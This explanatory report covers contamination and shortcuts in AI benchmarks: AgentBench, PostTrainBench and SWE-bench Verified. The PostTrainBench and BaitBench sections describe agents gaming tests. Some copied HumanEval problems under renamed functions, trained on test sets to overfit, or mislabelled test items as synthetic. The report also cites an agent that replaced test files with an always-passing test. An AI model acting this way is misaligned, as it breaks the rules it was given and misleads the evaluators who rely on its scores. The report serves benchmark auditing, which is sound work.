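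Some environments built for AgentBench also reuse older questions. The database questions come from five public datasets, including WikiSQL and WikiTableQuestions. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 add table rows, write new commands and reword instructions, partly to avoid leakage. The knowledge-graph questions come from three earlier question sets, limited to those that need at least five steps.

About half of the operating-system problems came from people, who adapted many of them from Stack Overflow. GPT-4 wrote most of the other half, and Liu and colleagues kept only problems whose sample solution worked. GPT-4 got the highest score in this environment, 42%. It was also the strongest model overall, but it may have had an advantage on questions it had written.

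### Training on AgentBench's task types

The best-documented case of training for AgentBench is *AgentTuning*, by Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team that includes four AgentBench authors. They collected 1,866 successful runs in six of the benchmark's eight environments and used them to fine-tune Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They called the data AgentInstruct and the resulting models AgentLM.

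The team first gathered 35,341 instructions. Those for ALFWorld, WebShop, Mind2Web and the knowledge graph came from existing training splits. The operating-system environment had no training split, so GPT-4 wrote tasks for it, each with a reference solution and a checking script. For the database, the team adapted questions from BIRD, another public dataset, and had GPT-4 write further tasks that change the data.

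GPT-4 then attempted most of the tasks, writing a short thought before each action. GPT-3.5 did some of the Mind2Web tasks to save money, and for some database tasks GPT-4 only added thoughts to a known solution. Zeng and colleagues kept a run only if it received full marks, or at least two-thirds of full marks on Mind2Web. About 5% of the instructions produced a usable run.

They drew 20% of the final training mix from these runs and 80% from ordinary conversations between users and ChatGPT. They tested the models on the six "held-in" environments, using different tasks from those in training, and on six "held-out" tasks for which AgentInstruct contained no runs. One held-out task was AgentBench's card game, and the others came from other benchmarks.

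| Task | Training runs | 7B model, before → after | 70B model, before → after | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 336 | 2.0 → 84.0 | 6.0 → 86.0 | 78.0 |
| WebShop | 351 | 4.4 → 63.6 | 1.5 → 64.9 | 58.6 |
| Mind2Web | 122 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 0.2 → 13.5 | 22.6 |
| Knowledge graph | 324 | 0.0 → 18.1 | 0.0 → 47.0 | 52.1 |
| Operating system | 195 | 8.3 → 17.4 | 9.0 → 21.5 | 36.8 |
| Database | 538 | 0.3 → 30.6 | 9.3 → 37.7 | 33.7 |
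| SciWorld (science experiments) | 0 | 5.9 → 13.7 | 7.9 → 20.8 | 36.4 |
| MiniWoB++ (simple computer tasks) | 0 | 0.0 → 28.9 | 0.7 → 60.7 | 69.4 |
| WebArena (tasks on realistic websites) | 0 | 1.2 → 0.7 | 0.6 → 3.8 | 6.3 |
| HotpotQA (questions about Wikipedia) | 0 | 22.6 → 22.3 | 37.5 → 41.6 | 52.1 |
| ReWOO (planning without feedback) | 0 | 48.3 → 50.9 | 55.1 → 66.0 | 79.7 |
| Digital card game | 0 | 0.0 → 7.0 | 5.0 → 23.5 | 50.0 |

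On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model went from almost complete failure to GPT-4's level after training that included only 336 household runs. The 70B model's 8-point lead over GPT-4 there is only about one standard error, because the test has just 50 tasks. Beating GPT-4 on WebShop also means little, because GPT-3.5 did so too, with 67.2. WebShop gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements, so a model can do fairly well once it has learned to search and click "buy".

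The Mind2Web gain may be an artefact of how the model was tested. Liu and colleagues measured 19% for the same 70B Llama 2 model before any training on agent tasks, which is higher than its score here after training. The two teams used different prompts and different numbers of tasks, and a weak model's score can depend heavily on such details.

Zeng and colleagues also trained models on only one of the two kinds of data. The table gives the models' overall scores. To calculate these, Zeng and colleagues divided each task's score by the average across the models they tested, so an average model scores 1.

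| Added training data | 7B, held-in | 7B, held-out | 70B, held-in | 70B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Agent runs only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 2.47 | 0.87 |
| Both | 1.96 | 0.67 | 2.55 | 1.40 |

For the 7B model, adding agent runs to the conversations raised the held-in score by 1.58 and the held-out score by only 0.03. The 13B model gained 1.68 on the held-in tasks and lost 0.03 on the held-out ones. These two models therefore improved almost entirely in the environments they had been trained on. The 70B model gained 0.42 on the held-out tasks, so it learned something more general, though its held-in gain was nearly four times as large.

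These held-out results are slightly too favourable. Zeng and colleagues excluded the held-out tasks from AgentInstruct, but they tried different mixes of the two kinds of data on the 7B model and chose the mix that scored best on those tasks. This is a mild form of the selection bias that arises when developers use HumanEval to choose a checkpoint.

The error analysis by Zeng and colleagues helps explain the gains on held-in tasks. The original Llama 2 models often repeated themselves or chose invalid actions, and the trained models did so much less. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that training brought out abilities the models already had. That may be right, but learning an environment's command format would produce the same improvement.

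### Whether the overlap check rules out leakage

Some of the AgentInstruct tasks came from GPT-4 or from public datasets, so Zeng and colleagues checked whether they included test problems. They searched for matching 10-grams (runs of 10 tokens), allowing up to 4 tokens to differ. A test problem's contamination rate was the share of its tokens that belonged to a matching run. They called a problem "dirty" if its rate was above 80% and "clean" if below 20%.

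| Environment | Contamination rate | Clean | In between | Dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 47.18% | 3 | 196 | 1 |
| Operating system | 15.95% | 95 | 49 | 0 |
| ALFWorld | 12.00% | 34 | 10 | 6 |
| Database | 4.72% | 277 | 23 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 3.40% | 170 | 7 | 0 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.34% | 149 | 1 | 0 |

The high figure for WebShop is mostly a false alarm, because its instructions follow a template. Many end with a phrase such as "and price lower than 60.00 dollars", so a request for a bedspread partly matches a request for a T-shirt. The six dirty ALFWorld problems are closer to their matches. For example, a test task to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine matched a training task to heat one and put it there. But the objects may be in different places, so the model can't just repeat the recorded run. These six problems also can't explain the gain, because the 70B model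 solved 43 of the 50 tasks. Even if it solved all six dirty ones, it solved 37 of the other 44, or 84%.

Zeng and colleagues go too far when they describe the lack of dirty problems in most environments as "proving that there is no data leakage". The method misses reworded problems, as it does with HumanEval. This matters most for the operating system environment, because GPT-4 wrote the training tasks and about half of the test problems, and it could have produced the same question twice in different words. The check also covered only the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't rule out that Llama 2 saw some of the older datasets in pretraining.

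Copied test problems probably do not explain most of the gains, because few problems matched closely and the scores rose far more than those few could account for. The more likely explanation is practice on the same kinds of task with the same commands, which an overlap check cannot rule out.

### How different a held-out task must be

Whether this practice makes a score misleading depends on what the score is meant to show. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue that the more general the claim about an agent, the more the test must differ from the tasks available during development. They distinguish four levels of generality and judge 17 agent benchmarks against them.

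| What the benchmark claims to measure | What its makers must hold out | Benchmarks that do so |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions, such as school mathematics problems | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that changes its layout | Problems from different conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
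| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Seven of the 17 benchmarks had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one. The makers of two of the seven planned to add new tasks but had not said they would hold any out.

Three of AgentBench's sources are on the list. WebShop passes as a test of shopping because it also tested its agent on real sites such as Amazon. Mind2Web passes as a test of web tasks in general because it held out two whole categories of website. ALFWorld fails as a test of household tasks in general because its held-out tests use new rooms and task instances but the same six task types as the training data. By this standard, AgentLM's 86% on ALFWorld is good evidence that it can do those six types of chore in unfamiliar rooms, but weak evidence that it can do other chores.

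Liu and colleagues kept the problems in AgentBench's test split secret, but the split used the same eight environments as the public development split. Supporting a claim about agents in general would require testing in environments that the model's developer had never seen.

Kapoor and colleagues also show that an agent can exploit an environment's rules without any training. In mid-2024, the agent STeP led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than double the best baseline from the benchmark's makers. STeP's developers had written procedures for the specific tasks in WebArena. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, the agent added "/user/" and the name to the web address. This was reasonable for their goal of handling a known set of tasks, but the procedure would fail if the site changed its addresses.

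The benchmark counts depend on judgement, because Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess how general a benchmark was meant to be. ALFWorld, for example, might have passed if they had classed it as a test of six fixed chores. They also consider it a flaw in the benchmarks that their makers so often left this unclear.

### Reporting on contamination and shortcuts

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contains a checklist for benchmark makers, with two items on contamination. In the paper's assessments, a benchmark met the first item if it had a private test set and the second if its makers planned regular updates. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, and BIRD both met the first and failed the second. AgentBench would have met the first only until its makers released the test split.

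An agent that can interfere with the grading can inflate its score even if the test set is private. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without doing any of the jobs, by replacing the test files with a test that always passes.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, bring such problems together under the term protocol validity. A benchmark has protocol validity if an agent needs the ability it is supposed to measure in order to earn a good score. They list five ways to get around that need: published answers, hidden files that the agent can reach, predictable patterns in how the tasks are made, feedback that reveals the target, and faults in the grading. Where a comparison is possible, they measure the effect as

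G = score with the shortcut − score without it

In one test built to expose such a weakness, the agent had to work out from data which variables cause which. The program that generated the problems always listed causes before their effects. An agent that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it, a difference (G) of 0.621. The agent had learned a rule of the environment and hardly needed the data.

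Shao and colleagues recommend that a report state which resources the agent could see, which ones its makers withheld, how much of the evaluation was audited, and the measured effect of any shortcut. They also want evaluators to keep the recorded runs so that others can check them. Their audit of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks did not include AgentBench. They looked for shortcuts in what the agents did during the test, and in a trial of the method they treated three answers recalled from memory as out of scope, so an evaluator needs a separate check for contamination.

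### Opportunity and proof

Developers of frontier models could easily have trained on AgentBench, since both splits are now public and Zeng and colleagues released their 1,866 runs publicly. None of the studies described here tested whether a leading model from 2024 or 2025 had seen AgentBench's test problems. The only evidence of contamination in these studies is therefore that developers had access to the data, which justifies caution about a high score but not a claim that a particular model trained on the test.

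Leading companies also seem to have had little reason to aim for a high AgentBench score. Zhu and colleagues collected the benchmarks that eight of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, used to present new models between January 2024 and March 2025. AgentBench is not on the list, although Amazon used a version of Mind2Web. A company may still have trained on ALFWorld or WebShop to improve its models' general ability as agents.

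Researchers now use AgentBench for training as well as testing. The October 2025 version from Liu and colleagues, AgentBench FC, is integrated with AgentRL, a system for training agents by reinforcement learning. According to the AgentRL abstract on the website Wizwand, open models trained with AgentRL on five agent tasks outperform GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model labelled "RL-trained on AgentBench FC" ranks first on a third-party AgentBench leaderboard, with 70.4%.

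That label could mean training on separate tasks or on the test problems themselves. Even if the tasks were separate, the result would mainly show how well a model can do after practising in these environments, so it is weak evidence that the Qwen model is a better agent than GPT-5 elsewhere. An evaluator could test for leaked problems by writing new shopping instructions for the same simulated shop. Testing whether the skill depends on familiar rules would also require changing the shop's layout and commands.

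## Benchmarks that ask an AI agent to raise a HumanEval score

AgentBench scores an agent on tasks that it carries out itself. In a newer kind of benchmark, the agent trains a second, smaller model, and the score is that model's result on an established test. *POSTTRAINBENCH* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses seven such tests, including HumanEval. The agent's only task is to raise the score, and HumanEval's problems and solutions are easy to download. The agent can therefore contaminate the result through its choice of training data.

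In each run, the agent gets one of four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one target test, ten hours on a single H100 GPU (a data-centre chip) and unrestricted internet access. It gets no starter code or training data, so it has to find or write the data, build the training program, fix whatever breaks and save its best model in a folder. Rank and colleagues ran most of the leading agents three times on each of the 28 combinations of seven tests and four base models, or 84 runs per agent. The language models ran in harnesses (software that gives them tools) such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode.

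### The rules and the judge

The instructions forbid the agent to train on the test's questions or answers, to change the evaluation script, or to fine-tune any model other than the one supplied. The agent may still read the questions, and it can run the evaluation script on the real test as often as time allows. Rank and colleagues call the test set "held-out", but it is held out only from the training data, and only if the agent obeys the instructions.

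Repeated testing can inflate the score even when the training data is clean, for the same reason that choosing a checkpoint by its HumanEval score does. Claude Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script per task, sometimes more, and the instructions have the agent submit its best model.

After the run, a second agent based on GPT-5.1 Codex reads the first agent's code and judges whether the first agent used test data or a forbidden model. The rules allow similar datasets that don't overlap with the test, but forbid using the test questions with new answers. The judge's instructions are inconsistent about borderline cases. They forbid data with unclear overlap, but also tell the judge to clear a run if the arguments against contamination outweigh those for it. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may err in both directions. It is likely to miss test problems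 inside a large downloaded dataset, because the code may show only the dataset's name.

A flagged run receives the score of the untrained base model, which averages 12.8% on HumanEval. If an agent reached 40% with three of the base models and the judge flagged its run on the fourth, its average would be about 33%. A low average can therefore mean poor training, broken rules or both.

### HumanEval results

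The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval, averaged over the four base models. The spread is one standard deviation over three runs.

| Agent or reference | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Official instruction-tuned models | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) | 42.4% (one run) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (OpenCode) | 40.2% ± 8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max (Codex CLI) | 32.0% ± 8.4 |
| Base models, few-shot | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex CLI) | 30.2% ± 11.8 |
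| Claude Opus 4.5 (Claude Code) | 29.3% ± 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex CLI) | 27.3% ± 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 24.7% ± 13.1 |
| Base models, zero-shot | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max (OpenCode) | 5.8% (one run) |

The order of the agents is uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Opus 4.6 by 15.5 points, but with three runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points. The harness can also affect scores a great deal. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 32.0% in Codex CLI but 5.8% in OpenCode, where the models ended up worse than they started, although the OpenCode figure comes from a single run.

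The two base-model rows differ only in how Rank and colleagues prompted the models. In the zero-shot row, the model gets only the problem, in a chat format, while in the few-shot row it first sees some solved examples, without the chat format. A base model has never learned to answer in a chat, so it often fails zero-shot because its output has the wrong form. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also used prompts with three examples to measure base models on HumanEval.

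Most agents in the March 2026 paper did no better with hours of training than the base models did with a few examples in the prompt. Rank and colleagues expect early gains on their benchmark to be fairly easy, because an agent can get them by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers. AgentLM's gains on AgentBench may have had a similar cause.

However, the few-shot average is only a rough guide to what the base models already knew. It combines scores of 67.7% for Qwen3-4B, 32.4% for SmolLM3-3B, 25.2% for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.5% for Gemma-3-4B. Training got Gemma to produce usable answers, but examples in the prompt did not.

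### A filter made of function names

Rank and colleagues describe one such run with Gemma, in which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to keep HumanEval out of the data it used to train the model. The agent first confirmed that the base model solved none of 20 HumanEval problems. It then searched the web for a public set of programming exercises and wrote a training program that dropped any example defining a function with a HumanEval name. Its first attempt used about 203,000 examples and hit a time limit after nearly six hours, with 38% of training done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the trained model scored 28.7% on 150 HumanEval problems. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, after nine hours and twenty minutes and $4.62 in model fees.

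The filter was a reasonable but weak precaution. It listed 70-odd names, while HumanEval has 164 problems. It also matched only exact definitions. A filter like this for the invented problem from the first section would search for `def count_above(` and miss the same function renamed `how_many_over` or translated into JavaScript, which defines functions with a different keyword. The CodeLlama experiment by Yang and colleagues showed how much training on such rewrites can raise a score. The filter can also remove a harmless function that shares a common name with a test problem.

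In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, leaving the logic, docstrings and tests unchanged. The name filter would have missed every copy, since `def count_above_custom(` does not contain `def count_above(`.

A filter that removes HumanEval problems from the training data also does not protect other tests. Agents often took training data from public sets such as MBPP, and the rules allow this when HumanEval is the target. If an agent trains the model on all 974 MBPP problems, an evaluator can no longer use MBPP to check whether the model's gain carries over to other programming exercises.

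### Which runs the judge flagged

Rank and colleagues later added more agents, and an audit of these produced 23 contamination flags across five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags, 8 of them on HumanEval, in 84 runs. Kimi K2.5 broke the rules on four tests, including HumanEval and the medical test HealthBench. MiniMax M2.5 broke them on the science test GPQA and the function-calling test BFCL. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

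Opus 4.6 made 12 HumanEval runs, three for each base model. The judge never flagged its work on SmolLM3, but if each flag belongs to a separate run, the judge flagged 8 of the other 9. If the penalty replaced those eight scores with values near 12.8%, the remaining four runs must have averaged close to 50% to produce the 24.7% in the results table.

There is only weak evidence that more capable agents are generally better at finding ways around the rules. Rank and colleagues suggest this because Opus 4.6 had both the highest overall score and the most flags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall, 1.6 points behind, with no flags. Opus 4.6 also made three times as many runs as Kimi K2.5 or MiniMax M2.5, so it had more opportunities to be caught.

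Rank and colleagues sort what the agents did into four kinds:

- Some agents loaded the test set and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 GPQA questions ten times, with a comment in the code that the aim was to overfit.
- Some wrote test problems into their scripts as if they were new examples. Kimi K2.5 labelled one such set as synthetic and "exactly like HumanEval format".
- Some studied the test and wrote exercises to match it. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and produced training data for those particular failures.
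- Opus 4.6 also trained on CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval.

Loading the test set as training data is clearly contamination. Writing exercises to match observed failures is harder to classify, because the agent may read the questions and may train on similar material. An agent may also use a derived dataset unintentionally, or mistake a badly labelled file for training data. BFCL's evaluation questions are stored online under the name "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on them, apparently without noticing what they were.

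The written rules seem to restrain agents on HumanEval. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task with Qwen3-1.7B and a Claude agent after removing four rules against specific kinds of cheating. The agent cheated in four of five runs, and the model scored 70.1%, 75.6%, 86.0% and 99.4% within two to four hours. Under the original rules, one ten-hour run had reached 53.0%. These are single runs, but they show how little a HumanEval score can mean, since a 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up level with the 99.3% that OpenAI lists for o4-mini.

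The same researchers' main experiment suggests that rules in a prompt are not enough to prevent cheating. They gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. Their judges classed 60.2% of runs as cheating under the basic prompt and 54.0% when the prompt also warned against such shortcuts. The tasks did not involve HumanEval, and the basic prompt already banned direct use of the test answers, so the result shows only that an extra warning had a small effect on these tasks.

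### Later versions and newer agents

According to its changelog, PostTrainBench repeated affected runs for five agents in March 2026 because agents had edited the chat template, the fixed format in which the evaluation presents a question. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 then added stricter audits and a majority vote among three judges, and corrected the HumanEval scoring.

A majority vote reduces errors that the judges make independently. If each judge wrongly flags 10% of clean runs, a majority of three will wrongly flag only 2.8%. If each catches 80% of contaminated runs, the majority will catch about 90%. The gain is much smaller when all three judges share a weakness. For example, none of them can find a HumanEval problem inside a downloaded dataset if they see only the line of code that loads the dataset.

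Newer agents score much higher. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which introduces a team of cooperating agents for this task, lists the HumanEval results below, along with the same scores of 12.8% for base models and 71.5% for official ones.

| Agent | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex CLI) | 64.0% |
| Kimi K3 (Claude Code) | 62.3% |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.2 (Claude Code) | 52.5% |
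| Grok 4.5 (Cursor) | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (Codex CLI) | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 47.3% |

The averages over all seven tests in the same table match the version 1.1 leaderboard, so these HumanEval scores appear to predate the version 1.2 correction and should not be compared with later ones. The table also gives no spread, but standard deviations in the March results were 8 to 13 points, so the 1.7-point gap between the first two agents is not meaningful, and even TrainExplorer's 6.5-point lead over the same model in Claude Code could be chance.

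TrainExplorer also uses test feedback more heavily. After each change to the training, one of its agents compares the new model's score and individual answers with the previous version's, and at the end the system submits the highest-scoring candidate. If the comparison uses PostTrainBench's own evaluation script, every round uses the real test problems. The rules permit this, but the final score then partly reflects how well the system has adapted to those 164 problems.

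### What a gain shows about the agent and the model

A clean gain is good evidence that the agent can find suitable data, write a working training program and keep to a time limit. An average of 64% is also far above the 31.5% that the base models reach with a few examples, so the best recent agents probably did more than correct the format of the answers. It is less clear how much of the remaining gain comes from better programming, because Gemma's few-shot score is so low.

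The gain shows much less about the trained model. The official models had to handle conversation, reasoning, several languages and safety as well as code, whereas the agent trained its model for one test. A model trained for HumanEval that reaches 60% is not necessarily better at programming than an ordinary assistant that scores 55%. Some of the gain may also come from HumanEval problems already in the base model's pretraining data, since Kocyigit and Yildirim found that clean post-training can bring back the effect of an earlier leak. The judge reads only the agent's code, so it cannot detect such a leak.

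A second test that the agent cannot see would give better evidence about both. Prasad and colleagues used such a test for their prediction tasks. On the tasks scored by accuracy, runs that the judges classed as cheating scored a median of 25 points lower on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with half a point lower for the other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this result does not independently confirm their verdicts, but the drop from public to hidden score still measures how much of a gain fails to carry over to the hidden test. For HumanEval, the equivalent would be new Python exercises of similar difficulty, given to the base model and the trained model in the same format. If training raised the HumanEval score by 40 points and the score on the new exercises by 35, the agent would have taught the model a skill that extends beyond HumanEval.

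## SWE-bench Verified as a replacement

New exercises in the style of HumanEval can show when a gain on the benchmark does not carry over to unseen problems, but the strongest models would solve nearly all of those exercises too. Developers turned to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing issues in real software projects, which OpenAI released in August 2024. Scores on it soon became standard in model announcements, but OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026 because many of the tests were faulty and every model it had checked could recall some of the material.

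### How a task is built and graded

SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which Verified comes, appeared in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, including the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Each task is based on a public issue (a bug report or request) and the pull request that resolved it. The pull request, a proposed set of code changes, contains both the fix and new tests for it. The fix serves as the reference answer, known as the gold patch.

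The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It can search and edit the files, but it does not see the tests. Suppose a project contains the `count_above` function from the first section with a mistake in it, and a user reports that it also counts numbers equal to the limit. The gold patch might be:

```diff
-    return sum(1 for v in values if v >= limit)
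+    return sum(1 for v in values if v > limit)
```

The grading program then runs two groups of tests:

```python
assert count_above([5, 5, 5], 5) == 0      # fails before the fix, passes after it
assert count_above([4, 9, 2, 7], 5) == 2   # passes both before and after
```

The tests on the top line check the repair, and those on the bottom line check that the agent has not broken anything that already worked. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. As with HumanEval, an agent can pass the tests by remembering a fix instead of working it out.

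### From 1,699 problems to 500

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, but found that some tasks were close to impossible. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, where a user reported in an issue that a function ignored its `copy` setting. To pass, the agent had to make the function issue a warning in the exact words the project's developers had chosen while discussing the pull request. The issue did not mention the warning.

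OpenAI hired 93 software developers with Python experience to review a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Counting a few other faults, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample.

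That left about 540 tasks. OpenAI kept as many of the longer ones as it could and drew the rest at random to reach 500. Even so, the reviewers estimated that a developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45.

With the best public harness, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. Some of the rise is due to Verified's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

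### The case for it over HumanEval

Unlike a HumanEval exercise, a SWE-bench task requires the agent to find the right place in a project with hundreds of files, understand code that other people wrote, and change it without breaking anything else. This is much closer to a programmer's ordinary work. In the 2026 Latent Space podcast episode *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins recalled that the field had few good tests of real-world coding when SWE-bench appeared.

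SWE-bench Verified was also attractive because models scored low on it, which left far more room to measure progress. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified, but had already reached about 90% on HumanEval. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said in the same interview that benchmarks tend to catch on when models get about 20% of the problems right.

SWE-bench Verified was never a held-out test. Hiding the tests from the agent while it worked made it harder for the agent to write code that merely satisfied the grader, but anyone could read those tests on GitHub, together with the issues and the gold patches. OpenAI also put the 500 tasks online for download on the day it announced them. Human reviewers had checked whether the tasks were fair but had not checked whether models had trained on them.

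OpenAI acknowledged this at the time, warning that models trained on internet text were "likely to be contaminated on the tasks". A canary string could not solve the problem. Glaese explained that OpenAI normally adds one to the benchmarks it publishes, but that the original projects on GitHub contain none. A developer could exclude every benchmark file and still train on Django's code, including all the fixes. The LessLeak-Bench search described earlier found 53 of the 500 tasks in StarCoder's training data.

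### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

If a model gives correct details about a task that aren't in the issue, they may come from its training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic for this. They gave each model the issue and the project's name, but none of the code, and asked for the path of a file that needed changing. They counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch.

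In a further experiment, the researchers took a file and deleted every function that the gold patch changes. The model had to write the missing functions from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the 5-gram overlap, the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also occur in the real code after the fix.

The table gives the results for OpenAI's o3, which has the highest accuracy on Verified, and Claude 4 Opus, which has the highest overlap.

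| Source of the tasks | Tasks | File named correctly (o3) | Same, if the issue contains no path (o3) | 5-gram overlap (Claude 4 Opus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |
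| RefactorBench (reorganising code) | 39 | 43% | 42% | 18.1% |
| An internal C# version of SWE-bench | 75 | 30% | 18% | 16.4% |

The paper's abstract compares the 76% with "up to 53%" for projects outside SWE-bench, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus on the seven popular projects. This small discrepancy does not affect the argument. The models cannot simply have copied a path from the issue, because the gap is just as large when the issue contains no path.

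According to Liang and colleagues, models do better on SWE-bench Verified than on other tasks from the same projects because they remember particular tasks, and they do better on it than on tasks from outside projects because they are biased towards the 12 projects in the benchmark.

### Other explanations for the gap

A programmer who has used Django for years could often name the right file from a bug report, and ordinary training on Django's public code could teach a model to do the same without memorising the test. The seven outside projects are meant to control for this, since NumPy, pandas and PyTorch are also popular. The 21-point gap for o3 is more than five standard errors, so it isn't chance. But Liang and colleagues compared project size and issue length only for Verified, RefactorBench and the C# tasks. If the outside projects are larger or less predictably organised, their files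 would be harder to guess.

The newer issues are a better control because they come from the same 12 projects. o3 scored 17 points lower on them than on Verified. OpenAI's filter may account for part of that gap, since it kept only tasks with clear descriptions. On the 200 other SWE-bench tasks, which were not selected for clarity, o3 scored 10 points higher than on the newer issues, a difference of about two standard errors. Training on the old fixes would produce such a gap, but so would knowing old code better than recent code.

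Clearer descriptions could also explain why o3 did better on Verified than on the other SWE-bench tasks. The difference is 7 points, with a standard error of nearly 4, so it could also be due to chance. The gap is therefore weak evidence that models had memorized the 500 Verified tasks in particular.

The overlap results have a similar weakness. Most of the functions the researchers removed had existed before the fix, and a fix may change only a line or two of a long function. A model that had memorized the old, faulty version would therefore get a high overlap without having seen the gold patch. The pattern also differs between models, and GPT-4.1's results give no sign of special exposure to Verified. Its overlap was 8.3% on Verified, 8.9% on RefactorBench and 11.5% on the C# tasks.

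Liang and colleagues also gave models only the lines of code that come before a change. The models then reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of tasks. The researchers did not run this experiment on other tasks, so it is unclear how often a strong model would write the same few lines without having seen them.

The experiments make it likely that the models knew older code from these 12 projects unusually well, but do not measure whether, or by how much, this inflated their benchmark scores. In the normal benchmark, an agent can find the faulty file by searching the project, so knowing the path in advance may save time without changing the result.

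### OpenAI's audit in February 2026

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best published score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the test, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

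| Flaw | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which reject valid fixes | 49 | The tests for a task from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions |
| Wide tests, which require more than the issue asks for | 26 | An issue from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 7 | |

In the `count_above` example, the tests would be too narrow if the original developer had moved the comparison into a new function, `strictly_above`, and the tests imported that function. An agent that only changed `>=` to `>` would fix the bug but fail the tests.

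Many flaws survived even though the filter removed two-thirds of the tasks. Watkins said that a faulty test is much easier to spot when the reviewer can compare it with a strong agent's best attempt, and such attempts were rarer in 2024. Glaese conceded that three reviews per task may have been too few.

The audit also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and decided to include it. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the test, so remembering such details in these tasks can have added at most 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score.

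OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task over several rounds, to see whether other companies' models had the same knowledge. A separate model judged how much each reply revealed. All three of the questioned models could reproduce parts of the fix or the task description for at least some tasks.

Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and returned details of the issue, the corrected line and its position in the file. It could hardly have guessed these, so it had almost certainly trained on the task or the pull request. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer to a Django task as the exact gold patch. The answer did contain the exact condition that the fix had added, but it put the condition too early in the function, before the step that looks for a username under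 another field name, so the model's recall was incomplete.

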